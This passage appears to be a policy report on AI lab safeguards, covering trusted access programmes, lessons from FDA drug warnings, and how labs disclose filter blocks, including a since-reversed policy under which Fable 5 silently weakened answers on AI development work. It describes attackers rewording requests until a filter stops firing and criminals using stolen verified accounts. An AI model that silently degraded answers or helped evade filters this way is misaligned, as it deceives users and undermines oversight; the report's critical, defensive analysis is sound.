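| Anthropic cyber: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations that do security work | Incident response, malware analysis and confirming that vulnerabilities are real |
| Anthropic cyber: Red Team Access | Organisations that carry out authorised attacks, with up to 75 users each | Penetration testing and writing exploits |
| Anthropic cyber: Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test critical systems such as power grids, with up to 25 users each | Testing those systems and researching the most severe techniques |
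| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Life science professionals | Research and development in biology |
| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber | Individuals and organisations that pass a review of identity, trust and intended use | Fewer blocks on approved security work, and more permissive models for a smaller group |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* replaced its single level with three in October 2026. Members use Claude Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. All members are still barred from activities such as extortion and mass destruction of data. Membership does not affect the biology filters, so a hospital that needs both cyber and biology access has to qualify for each separately.

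OpenAI started its programme in February, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) acknowledged that restrictions had caused friction for people acting in good faith, but still prohibited members from stealing data, creating malware or testing systems without permission. Approved applicants may receive different benefits, depending partly on the intended use and the risk. Anthropic's levels make it easier for applicants to see in advance what they will get. OpenAI also has a biology programme, which requires a verifiable affiliation and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission.

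#### Exclusion

A trusted access programme helps people who can prove what they do. In Anthropic's cyber programme, individuals can apply only for Defense Access, so an independent researcher who writes exploits for a living can't get the level meant for that work. A small testing firm without recognised credentials must have existed for at least a year, employ two certified testers and show evidence of recent work, which makes it hard for a new firm to qualify even if its staff are honest.

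In the spring, the jcmunera blog complained that Anthropic hadn't published its criteria or explained what approval would allow. The October guidance addressed most of that complaint. The newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) described a researcher who was blocked in the morning and approved three hours later, and suggested that Anthropic was looking for public work tied to an organisation. The approval was quick, but such a test would favour people who are already well known.

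Access for biology work has been narrower. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* accepts only selected institutions with service agreements. The company admits that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, only US organisations could use it.

Trusted access also does little for people who run into a filter only occasionally. A teacher preparing one lesson on viruses or a patient trying to understand a diagnosis is unlikely to apply for special access. Trusted access therefore can't replace making the general filter more accurate.

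#### Delay

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days and Red Team Access applications within two weeks, but high demand has slowed Red Team reviews. Specialized Access has no target time because the US government takes part in every review. Applicants who qualify for a lower level can use it while they wait. A company in the middle of a cyberattack may not be able to wait even two days, so defenders would need to apply before an emergency to have access in time.

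Biologists had to wait longer. Fable 5 came out on June 9, and on September 1 Anthropic announced that it had enrolled the first participants in its life sciences programme. In late August, when Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions (*Expanding our support for scientists*, 2026), Fable 5 was still sending professional biology questions to a weaker model.

#### Stolen accounts and hidden purposes

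An identity check doesn't prevent someone from stealing the account later, and this risk grows with the number of users in the programme. If each account had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being stolen in a year, a programme with 10,000 users would have about ten thefts a year on average, each giving a criminal looser safeguards than the public gets.

Both companies have responded with stricter login rules. Anthropic requires multi-factor authentication at every level. From December 15, 2026, even Defense Access will require phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication and will no longer allow long-lived access keys. IT Brief New Zealand reports that individuals who use OpenAI's most cyber-focused models must turn on its Advanced Account Security, while organisations can instead attest that they use phishing-resistant logins. An attestation is weaker than a technical requirement because it relies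 on the organisation's word. Anthropic also pays outside firms to monitor public forums and black markets for leaked credentials.

Verified people can also lie about their work. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes users who concealed their location and their purpose. An identity check would have made it harder to hide their location, but a scientist at a real institution might pass the check and still hide the purpose of an experiment. Monitoring therefore has to continue after approval. For this reason, Anthropic normally requires members of its cyber programme to let it retain their data, but it exempts some organisations, which makes misuse by their staff harder to detect.

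A lab can avoid some of these problems by giving people the results of a model's work without letting them direct the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes tools in which Mythos searches a company's code and returns a list of flaws and suggested repairs. Users can't tell it to write an exploit, so a stolen account is less useful to a criminal. But the list could still help an attacker who gets it before the company fixes the flaws. The approach also works much better for defenders who want a patch than for testers who need to explore how an attack would unfold.

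## What happens when a warning is too strong or comes too late?

Researchers have had time to study what happened after drug regulators added or removed warnings. Like AI labs, regulators can act too strongly or too late, and some of their mistakes took years to correct.

| Medicine | What happened in the United States | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Antidepressants | Boxed warning for children and adolescents in 2004, extended to young adults in 2007 | Researchers still dispute whether the warning did more harm than good |
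| Varenicline, for stopping smoking | Boxed warning in 2009 | FDA removed it in 2016 after a large trial |
| Clozapine, for schizophrenia | Pharmacies needed a blood test result before dispensing it | FDA ended the requirement in 2025 but kept the boxed warning |
| Menopausal hormone therapy | Boxed warning in 2003 | FDA began removing most of it in 2025 |
| Rofecoxib, for arthritis and pain | Heart risk added to the label in 2002 | The manufacturer withdrew the drug in 2004 |

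### Antidepressants and young people

In October 2004, the FDA required every antidepressant to carry a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, about suicidal thoughts and behavior in children and adolescents. *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?* (Pies, 2026) describes the analysis behind the decision, which pooled 24 short randomised trials with over 4,400 young patients. About 4% of those on antidepressants had suicidal thoughts or behavior, compared with 2% of those on a placebo, or roughly one extra case for every 50 patients treated.

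None of the patients in these trials died by suicide, according to *Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors and suicidality in children and young adults*. Most of the suicidal events were thoughts rather than attempts, and such thoughts are a poor predictor of suicide. The trials therefore gave good evidence that the drugs made some young people feel worse at first, but little information about deaths.

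FDA wanted doctors to watch young patients more closely. Many doctors seem to have prescribed less instead. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior*, studied the records of 11 US health plans. They measured the trends from 2000 to 2003, projected them forward, and compared the projections with what happened from 2005 onwards. They left out the months in between, when FDA's advisories and the news coverage were appearing. These are the differences from the projections at the end of 2006:

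| Age | Antidepressant use | Poisonings with psychiatric drugs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 17 | 31.0% lower | 21.7% higher |
| 18 to 29 | 24.3% lower | 33.7% higher |
| 30 to 64 | 14.5% lower | 5.2% higher, which could be chance |

Antidepressant use had been rising before the warnings, so some of the drop is expected growth that did not occur. Suicides did not change in any age group.

Lu and colleagues counted poisonings with psychiatric drugs because hospitals recorded suicide attempts inconsistently. About 80% of these poisonings are suicide attempts, but they account for only 38% of all attempts. The count could therefore rise if more attempts involved these drugs, even if total attempts stayed the same. When the researchers counted poisonings with any drug, the increase among adolescents shrank to 13.9% and the increase among young adults disappeared. The main result was also small, at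 about 77 extra poisonings a quarter among 2.5 million young people.

Catherine Barber, Matthew Miller and Deborah Azrael objected strongly in a response that the blog 1boringoldman (2014) reprinted in *its origin…*. They found no rise in suicide attempts in national data, and attributed the rise that Lu and colleagues reported to an unusual measure of attempts. Two of the three had co-written the paper that Lu and colleagues cited to support that measure. Lu, Simon and Soumerai answered in *Authors’ reply to Olfson and Schoenbaum* that the standard injury codes were worse, because their use varied between health systems and over time.

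Even a perfect count of attempts would not fix what Pies calls the ecological fallacy. The study shows that antidepressant use fell and poisonings rose in the same population, but not that the young people who went without antidepressants were the ones who poisoned themselves.

Ten years later, *Intended and unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings* (Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 34 studies, 11 of which met its standards for avoiding bias. Several showed less mental health care after the warnings, followed by marked increases in poisonings and suicide deaths. Only one study had checked whether doctors monitored patients more closely, as FDA intended, and it found no evidence that they did. According to Patient Care Online (2024), Soumerai recommended that FDA downgrade the boxed warning to a routine one or remove it. Soumerai and Lu worked on both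 this review and the 2014 study, so the review isn't an independent check on that study.

*Duty to Warn*, a defence of the boxed warning, interprets the drop in prescribing as doctors taking more care. It cites research that found young people with newly diagnosed depression became more likely to receive psychotherapy, and that antidepressant use returned to its earlier level within five years. However, Lu and colleagues cite studies that found no increase in psychotherapy. *A 10-Year Analysis of the Effects of Media Coverage of Regulatory Warnings* found that the effects on prescribing in the Netherlands and the UK were temporary, and that use of the main class of antidepressants doubled over the decade.

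There is convincing evidence that the warnings reduced prescribing for several years, but much weaker evidence that this led to more suicide attempts or deaths. Nobody has shown that the warnings prevented any. Regulators also haven't settled on a common approach. In October 2026 the UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA (2026), announced a new boxed warning about suicidal thoughts for the leaflets that come with antidepressants. It said the aim was "not to discourage use", but the FDA hadn't intended its warning to discourage use either.

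If health plans had agreed on a reliable way to record suicide attempts before 2003, researchers wouldn't have had to argue for a decade about whether poisonings were a good substitute measure, and part of this dispute could have been avoided. An AI lab can avoid a similar argument by deciding how to measure the effects of a tighter filter before introducing it.

### Effects on people outside the warning

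The boxed warning covered only children and adolescents until May 2007, when FDA extended it to adults under 25. Yet by the end of 2006, use had already fallen among people of all ages. This is called a spillover effect. Combining Lu and colleagues' percentages with the size of each age group gives a rough idea of how large it was:

| Age | People in the study | Drop in the share taking antidepressants | Fewer people taking them |
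|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 17 | 1.1 million | 0.70 percentage points | about 8,000 |
| 18 to 29 | 1.4 million | 1.22 percentage points | about 17,000 |
| 30 to 64 | 5 million | 1.62 percentage points | about 81,000 |

More than 90% of the people missing from the antidepressant figures were therefore outside the age group that the boxed warning covered at the time. Antidepressant use fell by the largest percentage among adolescents, but there were many more adults, and they were far more likely to take antidepressants.

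News coverage probably explains some of this. Lu and colleagues quote headlines such as "FDA links drugs to being suicidal", which doesn't mention age, so a reader in their forties could easily have thought the warning applied to them.

The spillover also weakens the study. The researchers included adults as a comparison group because the warnings weren't aimed at them, but that comparison is less useful if the warnings affected adults too. And if less treatment leads to more poisonings, poisonings should arguably have increased among adults as well. They didn't, perhaps because untreated depression is more dangerous in the young, or because something other than the drop in treatment caused the increase among young people.

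Spillover from an AI filter can be just as hard to see. A teacher who has only heard jokes about Fable 5's filters might still choose another product. So when a lab changes a biology filter, it should check whether people also ask fewer questions about chemistry or medicine. It should also be careful about using people who ask about those subjects as a comparison group, since they may have heard about the change.

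### Varenicline and the trial that removed a warning

Varenicline, sold as Chantix, helps people stop smoking. After it reached the market, the FDA received reports of serious changes in mood and behavior among people taking it. But quitting smoking can itself cause depression and agitation, so the reports couldn't show whether varenicline was responsible. In 2009, the agency required a boxed warning and ordered the manufacturers of varenicline and a similar medicine, bupropion, to run a trial large enough to measure the risk (FDA, 2016).

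The trial, called EAGLES, enrolled 8,144 smokers in 16 countries. About half of the smokers had a psychiatric diagnosis. Researchers randomly assigned participants to varenicline, bupropion, nicotine replacement or a placebo for 12 weeks, then followed them for 12 more.

| | Varenicline | Bupropion | Nicotine replacement | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant psychiatric side effects, no diagnosis | 3.1% | 3.5% | 3.3% | 4.1% |
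| Significant psychiatric side effects, with a diagnosis | 12.2% | 11.8% | 9.8% | 9.5% |
| Stayed off cigarettes in weeks 9 to 24, no diagnosis | 25% | 19% | 18% | 11% |
| Stayed off cigarettes in weeks 9 to 24, with a diagnosis | 18% | 14% | 13% | 8% |

The placebo results help explain the reports. Even without a drug, about 4% of smokers with no psychiatric diagnosis and nearly 10% of those with one had significant problems. Their doctors might reasonably have blamed varenicline if they had been taking it.

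Among people with a psychiatric diagnosis, varenicline may have caused problems for about 27 more patients in every 1,000 than placebo did. It also helped about 100 more in every 1,000 to stay off cigarettes. Most of the problems were temporary and didn't require a hospital stay. In December 2016, FDA removed the boxed warning about these effects and added the trial's results to an ordinary warning lower on the label. FDA's outside advisers had voted for removal by only 10 to 9, according to *FDA Removes Black Box Warning from Varenicline's Label* (Kelley, 2016).

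The 2009 warning turned out to be too strong, but it was reasonable given the evidence at the time. FDA could correct it because the agency ordered the trial when it added the warning. Without the trial, it would probably have kept receiving reports it couldn't interpret, many of them from doctors who had read the warning and were looking for the problem.

A lab that tightens a filter because of one worrying report can start a controlled study the same day. For example, if the report suggests that a model helps beginners write attack code, the lab could randomly assign testers to use either the model with the looser filter or the tools attackers already have, and compare what they produce. The group using existing tools would serve as the control, like the placebo group in EAGLES. Anthropic's check that weaker models could find the flaws in Amazon's report was a small step toward such a study,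 but it had no human testers.

Such a study could take weeks rather than seven years. It can measure how much a model helps people, but not how often someone will use that help to cause a catastrophe, so the lab still has to estimate that separately.

### Two restrictions that ended in 2025

Clozapine treats people with schizophrenia who haven't improved on other drugs. In some patients it causes severe neutropenia, a shortage of the white blood cells that fight infection, which can be fatal. For years, patients in the United States could get it only through a restricted programme. Doctors, pharmacies and patients had to enrol, and the pharmacy could dispense the drug only after the patient's blood test had been reported. These requirements sometimes left patients without the drug, and Psychiatric News (2025) reports that some of these interruptions were life-threatening.

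FDA began re-evaluating the clozapine programme in September 2023 as part of its regular review of all such programmes, according to its *Information on Clozapine* (2025). Staff asked whether the risk had changed since FDA approved the drug in 1989, whether doctors now understood that risk better, and how consistently they tested patients' blood. The studies covered 20 years of data. Worst Pills, Best Pills reports that in one study, of 6,488 Veterans Affairs patients, severe neutropenia by the third month occurred at a rate of 9.6 cases per 1,000 patient-years. FDA's advisers voted 14 to 1 to scale the programme back, and in February 2025 the agency stopped expecting anyone to take part.

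FDA removed the paperwork for clozapine because doctors now knew about the drug's risk and the label was enough to manage it. FDA (2025) states that the risk never reaches zero, and the agency kept both the boxed warning and the advice to test patients' blood. The case for removal therefore depended on what the paperwork added to the other safeguards, whereas the varenicline trial had measured the danger itself.

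AI labs can apply the same test to each of their safeguards. Suppose a lab's identity check delays 5,000 honest users a month. If the lab finds that its classifiers and account monitoring already stop nearly everyone the check stops, it can drop the check without claiming that the model has become less dangerous.

The FDA's decision on menopausal hormone therapy was more controversial. In the 1990s, more than a quarter of US women took estrogen, partly because they expected it to prevent heart disease and dementia. Perrone (2025) reports in *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* that a 2002 study of over 26,000 women linked two types of hormone pills to strokes, blood clots and breast cancer. Prescriptions then plummeted among women of all ages, and estrogen drugs had to carry a boxed warning.

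The risks turned out to depend on age. A new analysis of the same study, published in September 2025, found no increase in heart problems for women in their 50s who took estrogen-based drugs, but an increase for women in their 70s. The results for women in their 60s were unclear. The warning had also covered vaginal creams that deliver much lower doses than pills.

In November 2025, the FDA announced that it would take most of the warning out of the box and keep the information lower on the label. A boxed warning about cancer of the womb lining remains. The FDA has since approved new labels for a first group of six products, and 29 companies have proposed changes.

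Critics objected to how FDA reached the decision. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, invited a dozen experts instead of consulting a standing advisory committee. The experts overwhelmingly favoured hormone therapy, and many prescribed the drugs or consulted for their makers. Makary called formal committees "bureaucratic, long, often conflicted and very expensive". Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research replied that skipping scientific scrutiny undermined the agency's credibility.

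Others thought officials had exaggerated the benefits. JoAnn Manson of Harvard Medical School supported removing the warning because it "scares everyone away", but thought the evidence for overall health benefits was less conclusive than Makary had suggested. Consultant360 reports that the American Society of Clinical Oncology, which represents cancer doctors, reminded patients that hormone pills and patches remain unsuitable after breast cancer.

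The evidence for treating women in their 50s differently from women in their 70s looks good. The case for removing the boxed warning at every age is weaker, because the analysis with reassuring results for younger women also found a risk for older ones. Similarly, an AI lab that finds most of its wrong blocks among nurses and students could loosen the filter for the kinds of questions they ask without loosening it for everyone.

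The hormone warning lasted 22 years, about three times as long as varenicline's, although many doctors and companies had wanted to change it. Even when better evidence arrives, someone has to be responsible for reviewing the restriction, so a filter rule needs a named owner as well as a review date.

### Rofecoxib and the cost of waiting

Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, was meant to relieve pain with fewer stomach ulcers than older painkillers. Over 80 million people took it. FDA's *Vioxx (rofecoxib) Questions and Answers* (2004) gives most of these dates:

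| Date | Evidence | Action |
|---|---|---|
| May 1999 | No extra heart attacks or strokes among about 5,000 patients | FDA approves the drug |
| June 2000 | More heart attacks than with naproxen, an older painkiller, in a trial called VIGOR | Merck submits the results to FDA |
| February 2001 | The same trial | FDA's advisers discuss it |
| April 2002 | The same trial and other data | FDA adds the heart risk to the label |
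| September 2004 | About twice the risk of a placebo, in a trial called APPROVe | Merck withdraws the drug |

In the VIGOR trial, 0.5% of patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% on naproxen. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* notes that the first explanation was that naproxen protected the heart, which would have made rofecoxib look bad by comparison.

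*Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004) tested that explanation after the withdrawal. It combined 11 observational studies and found that naproxen reduced heart attacks by only about 14%. A harmless drug would then have looked about 1.16 times as risky as naproxen (1 / 0.86), whereas VIGOR's figures implied about five times. The researchers also pooled the randomised trials in the order their results became available. By the end of 2000, patients on rofecoxib had 2.3 times as many heart attacks as the comparison groups (95% interval 1.2 to 4.3). The researchers concluded that the drug should have left the market several years earlier.

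Joseph Ross and colleagues later pooled 30 of Merck's placebo-controlled trials of rofecoxib, including unpublished ones, with 20,152 participants (Medical Xpress, 2009). HealthDay reports that in the trials completed by December 2000, the risk of death or a serious heart or clotting problem was about 2.2 times as high with rofecoxib as with placebo. With six more months of data, the estimated increase in risk fell to 35%, and by September 2004 it was 43%. The early evidence correctly pointed to harm but greatly overstated its size.

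The evidence was also less clear at the time than it looks now. By the end of 2001, the pooled trials gave a relative risk of 2.93 against naproxen but only 1.04 against a placebo, according to AAFP's *Tips from Other Journals*. The interval around the placebo figure ran from 0.34 to 3.12, too wide to show whether the drug raised the risk. Jenkins and Seligman, two FDA officials, noted in *Analysis and recommendations for Agency action regarding non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* (2005) that two long placebo-controlled trials in people with early Alzheimer's disease had found no significant difference in heart problems.

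So the evidence in late 2000 justified a prominent warning and a trial designed to settle the question, though it probably didn't prove that Merck should withdraw rofecoxib. The label didn't change until 22 months after the VIGOR submission. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* reports that scientists urged FDA to request more safety trials, but that the agency asked only for precautions on the label. FDA gained the power to order such trials in 2007, in time for varenicline. The trial that led Merck to withdraw the drug was testing whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel.

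Doctors' reports were unlikely to expose this risk, because heart attacks are common in older people and a single case doesn't look unusual. Health records might have done better. Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, used the records of UK family doctors. For each patient who had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure, they compared rofecoxib use in the three months beforehand with the same patient's use in earlier periods. The first two years of data already showed a clear association, with nearly four times the risk. Over the full five years, the estimate fell to 1.8 times.

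The two-year figure is probably too high. As a new drug becomes more popular, patients are more likely to be taking it in a recent period than in an earlier one, whether or not it harms them. A second method, which compared patients with similar people who hadn't had a heart problem, took three years to find an association and estimated the overall increase at 18%. Either method would still have found an association before September 2004.

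Moslemzadeh and colleagues mention a possible 1.3 million extra heart problems worldwide, an estimate that applies the excess in APPROVe to all 80 million users. The real number is probably far lower because many people took rofecoxib for much less time than the patients in that trial, but even a tenth of 1.3 million would be 130,000.

AI misuse can be hidden in the same way. If a model helped criminals commit 10% more fraud, no single case would look unusual, and investigators who read conversations one at a time might never notice the increase. A lab would need to compare rates, for instance before and after a filter change. It would also need to keep combining evidence from its bug bounties, investigations and outside tests, because results that look weak separately can be convincing together. If staff have a reassuring explanation for a bad result, as with naproxen, they should test it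 immediately.

### What people do instead

The benefit of removing a drug depends on what patients take next. After rofecoxib left the market, Jenkins and Seligman concluded that the older painkillers in the same family probably raised the risk of heart problems too, and recommended a boxed warning for all the prescription ones. Patients who switched from rofecoxib to one of them may have benefited less than expected.

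*An observational study of the discrediting of COX-2 NSAIDs in Australia* (Parkinson, Doljagore and colleagues, 2011) used prescription records to track which other medicines older women switched to when Merck withdrew the rofecoxib they were using.

The figures that Anthropic and OpenAI have published on their filter changes count blocks, fallbacks and interventions, not what people did afterwards. The operator who sold covert access to Claude moved biology requests to other companies' models, and Cursor advised programmers whose code Opus 4.7 had blocked to try a different model. These examples show that both harmful and harmless users switch, but not how many.

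A block is less useful if attackers can easily switch to another tool. If most nurses and students give up when a filter stops them, a lab that expects them to rephrase the question will underestimate the harm of each wrong block.

A lab could measure part of this itself. During a gradual rollout to a random group of users, it can compare how often people with the old and new filters rephrase a question, accept the weaker model's answer, end the session or fail to return the following week. The lab can't see what they do on other companies' products, so it would have to survey a sample of them, and attackers probably wouldn't answer even if honest users did.

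## What should users be told about a safeguard and its changes?

What people do after a filter stops them depends partly on whether they know it happened. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, users saw a notice if a cybersecurity or biology filter sent their request to a weaker model. But if they asked for help building advanced AI models, they could get a deliberately weakened answer with no notice.

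### The hidden safeguard in Fable 5

Anthropic disclosed this limit in the model's 319-page system card. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* described the disclosure as "tucked away on page 13". In the launch announcement, which far more people were likely to read, Anthropic promised notices for its other new filters but didn't mention the hidden one.

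*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original version of the passage, which Anthropic has since rewritten. The safeguard covered work such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train a model across many chips. Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively. Anthropic listed three ways of doing this: changing the prompt, shifting the model's internal numbers as it worked, or fine-tuning a small part of the model.

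Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. On a service with 10 million requests a day, that would be 3,000 weakened answers. The effect on those organisations could have been large. If they sent 0.1% of all requests and received all the weakened answers, the safeguard would have weakened 30% of their answers. If they were heavy users who sent 1% of requests, the figure would be 3%.

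Anthropic's stated reason was that it worried about helping other developers build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but it expected some developers to ignore the ban.

Researchers protested within hours. Goldman quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, as calling the policy "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, as calling it "secret sabotage". Other critics objected to the limit itself. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would still use its best model for AI research while hindering everyone else.

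Anthropic ended the secrecy the day after launch. The company apologised and called it "the wrong tradeoff" in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). Flagged requests would now fall back to Claude Opus 4.8, and users would be notified every time. The limit on AI development work stayed, so the change did not address Howard's objection.

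### The argument for secrecy

Anthropic had kept the safeguard hidden because people can probe a visible one. An attacker who sees a notice after every block can keep rewording the request until the notice stops appearing.

Suppose each new wording has a 5% chance of getting past the filter. After 20 independent attempts, the attacker has a 64% chance of at least one success. To lower that to about 10%, the lab has to cut the chance per attempt to 0.5%, which probably means blocking many more harmless requests that resemble the attack. With a hidden safeguard, some attempts still get through, but the attacker can't easily tell which answers are at full strength, so the lab can keep the filter narrow. Anthropic said this had let it release Fable 5 quickly with very few false positives.

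The argument for secrecy is weaker for AI development than for many other subjects, because a rival lab that asks for faster training code can check the answer by running the code and timing it. Secrecy works best when answers are hard to check, but honest users can't check those answers either.

mkotlikov, in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, makes the simplest reply, which is that users can recover from a visible mistake but can't detect a silent one. A researcher who sees a fallback can reword the question or try another model. One who gets a silently weakened answer may spend days looking for the fault in their own work. If the silent mistake wastes five hours and the visible one wastes ten minutes, a visible filter could be wrong 30 times as often before it did as much direct harm.

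thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, sympathises with Anthropic's reasoning but argues that the damage spreads well beyond the affected requests. Whenever an answer about machine learning looked odd, users would wonder whether Anthropic had tampered with it. thezvi would rather have a visible filter that fires ten times as often. Many people on social media were already insisting that the true rate must be much higher than 0.03%, and they had no way to find out.

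Hiding a safeguard also deprives the lab of evidence it needs. Users can't report mistakes they don't notice, so Anthropic would have received few useful complaints about the hidden filter whether or not it was accurate.

When Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it warned that false positives would rise, but it didn't publish the rate before or after the change. By September it listed AI development among the filter categories with the fewest false positives, so any increase seems to have been small or temporary. This evidence is thin because Anthropic describes the measurement in two ways. Its developer documentation refers to low volumes of false positives, while its help centre refers to the lowest rates. A filter that handles few requests can make few mistakes in total and still be wrong most of the time.

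A lab has more reason to hide how it detects misuse than to hide the changes it makes to an answer. If investigators quietly review an honest customer's account because it looks suspicious, the customer still gets the answer they asked for.

### Four things a lab can disclose

A lab doesn't have to choose between telling users everything and telling them nothing. It can make four separate disclosures:

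| Disclosure | What a user can do with it | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| A block or fallback occurred | Retry, appeal, or treat the answer as a weaker model's | Which attempts got through |
| The reason | Reword the request or apply for the right kind of access | Which filter fired |
| The policy behind it | Plan work in advance and argue against a bad rule | What the lab is watching for |
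| A dated record of changes, with error rates | Know when to try again and check the lab's claims | When the filter changed, and the rough odds of getting past it |

The argument for secrecy applies mainly to telling users that a filter blocked them. Once attackers know that, they gain little from learning the category, since someone who asked for malware can guess which filter fired. Even a lab that fully accepted the argument could still publish its rules and error rates, which don't reveal the result of any single attempt.

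In June, Anthropic published its policy and the estimated share of traffic, but withheld the first two disclosures. This invited suspicion because users knew that Anthropic was weakening some answers but not which ones. Hiding the policy too would only have delayed the protest until someone leaked it.

Anthropic was also giving immediate notices for biology, where it thought misuse could be catastrophic. If it could accept the risk of probing there, it is hard to see why AI development needed more secrecy. Anthropic explained that a robust visible filter takes time to build, but in biology it had handled the same problem by launching an overly broad visible filter and refining it later.

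A lab could also delay the notice, for example by sending each customer a weekly list of limited answers. This would slow down an attacker who relies on quick feedback, but an honest user might build a week's work on one of those answers before seeing the list.

A lab can also make probing more expensive. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the company now charges for some requests that it blocks before producing any output, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get round its safeguards. The charge applies to biology, AI development and attempts to extract the model's private reasoning, but not to cybersecurity.

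Fable 5 launched at $10 per million input tokens (short pieces of text). At that price, a blocked request of 412 tokens, the size in Anthropic's example, costs about 0.4 cents, so an attacker could make 10,000 attempts for about $41. A biologist who attached 200,000 tokens of research papers would pay about $2 for a wrongly blocked request, and then pay again for the weaker model's answer. The charge may discourage very large automated campaigns, but it won't stop a patient attacker who uses short prompts.

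### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell people

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Block | A notice in its apps, a label naming the model that answered, and a refusal marker for developers | For GPT-5.6, a message during an extra check, then either the answer or "This content can't be shown" |
| Reason | One of five categories with a short explanation, or neither | Older messages named cybersecurity or biology; the GPT-5.6 messages name neither |
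| Policy | A detailed list for cybersecurity and shorter lists for biology and AI development | General usage policies, with advice on narrowing a request |
| Record of changes | Dated posts and system card changelogs, with error rates for some changes | Test results in some system cards, but no false-positive rate on live traffic in its guidance |

#### Notices and reasons

Anthropic's apps notify the user when the model switches, and the weaker model stays selected for the rest of the conversation. Users can turn off automatic switching, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. If they do, a block pauses the conversation, and they decide whether to edit the request or send it to another model.

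People who use Claude through another company's product may see none of this. Anthropic sends the developer a normal response with a refusal marker, not an error, and the developer decides what to show. A developer can ask Anthropic to retry blocked requests on a weaker model. After one such retry, Anthropic may send later requests in that conversation straight to the weaker model for about an hour. Those responses name the model but don't carry the usual marker for a switch, so a developer who checks only for the marker won't notice the switch.

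Anthropic's five categories are cybersecurity, biology, AI development, extraction of the model's reasoning, and other harms. A category doesn't always explain the block, because the filters also check files, search results and the model's memory. Suppose a teacher asks for a lesson plan and attaches a textbook chapter that sets off the biology filter. The message "an attached file triggered the biology filter" would help the teacher more than the word "bio". An attacker could use the extra detail to narrow down what to change, but could get much the same information by removing the files one at a time.

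OpenAI told GPT-5.6 users that seeing one of its safeguard messages doesn't by itself mean it has found a violation. This is sensible, since most flags are probably false alarms. An older OpenAI message referred to "multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk", which sounds more like an accusation but names the subject, so the user had some idea of what to change. A better message would name the subject and add that the system often flags harmless work.

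#### Policies and records

In July, Anthropic published the four levels it uses to sort cybersecurity work for Fable 5. It blocks prohibited uses such as ransomware and high-risk dual-use work such as penetration testing, and it aims to allow benign work such as debugging. The remaining level is low-risk dual-use work, such as scanning public systems. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks "a large fraction". Anthropic is candid about this safety margin, but a user can't predict whether a request at that level will be blocked.

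The company's record of changes is harder to follow. According to its help centre, Anthropic updated the biology filter in its own products on August 6, 2026, and Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's services will get the update later. Anthropic has since added Fable 5.2, released in November, to the same page, but the page still lists the update as pending for those services. A hospital that uses Fable through one of them can't tell from the page whether it has the old filter or the new one.

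The changelog in Fable 5's system card is better because it says when Anthropic replaced its description of the hidden safeguard and which sections Anthropic changed. But the revised card no longer contains the original description or the 0.03% estimate, so readers have to find them in copies made by people like Willison. A lab that corrects a document should keep the earlier version available alongside the corrected one.

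#### Appeals

Anthropic and OpenAI both let people report a wrong block. Anthropic offers feedback buttons in its apps and a form for appealing blocks on developers' requests. OpenAI has a thumbs-down button, and asks people with repeated problems to send its support team the exact message, the time and the request's ID number. It warned GPT-5.6 users that feedback would not immediately lift extra checks on their accounts.

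Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* explains how to contest more serious actions. People with a banned account can fill in an appeal form, members of a suspended organisation can request a review, and users who think a warning was mistaken can send an email. Anthropic sets no deadline for replying and tells people to expect longer waits than usual.

A single wrong block and an account ban should have different kinds of appeal. A student whose biology question is blocked wants an answer within a minute, so a review a week later would mainly give the lab evidence. A quick second check by a more accurate model would help the student more. Someone who loses an account may lose access to months of work, which justifies a human review with a deadline and a written reason.

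### How drug regulators announce a change

Drug regulators use the label as the permanent record. In the United States, manufacturers must list recent changes to the most important sections, such as boxed warnings and dosage, near the top of a prescription drug's label. Each entry gives the month and year of the change and stays there for at least a year. A line in the margin marks the new text, so a doctor who already knows the drug can go straight to it.

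Few doctors reread drug labels, so manufacturers also send letters to prescribers, often at the regulator's request. US rules distinguish letters about a serious danger, letters about other important prescribing information, and letters that correct something misleading in earlier advertising or labelling. AI labs could send similar correction letters. Anthropic, for example, could have sent one to say which of its two uses of the 85% biology figure was right.

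The FDA also publishes safety notices for the public, which typically explain what the agency found and what patients and doctors should do. It publishes some of them while the investigation continues.

#### Do the announcements work?

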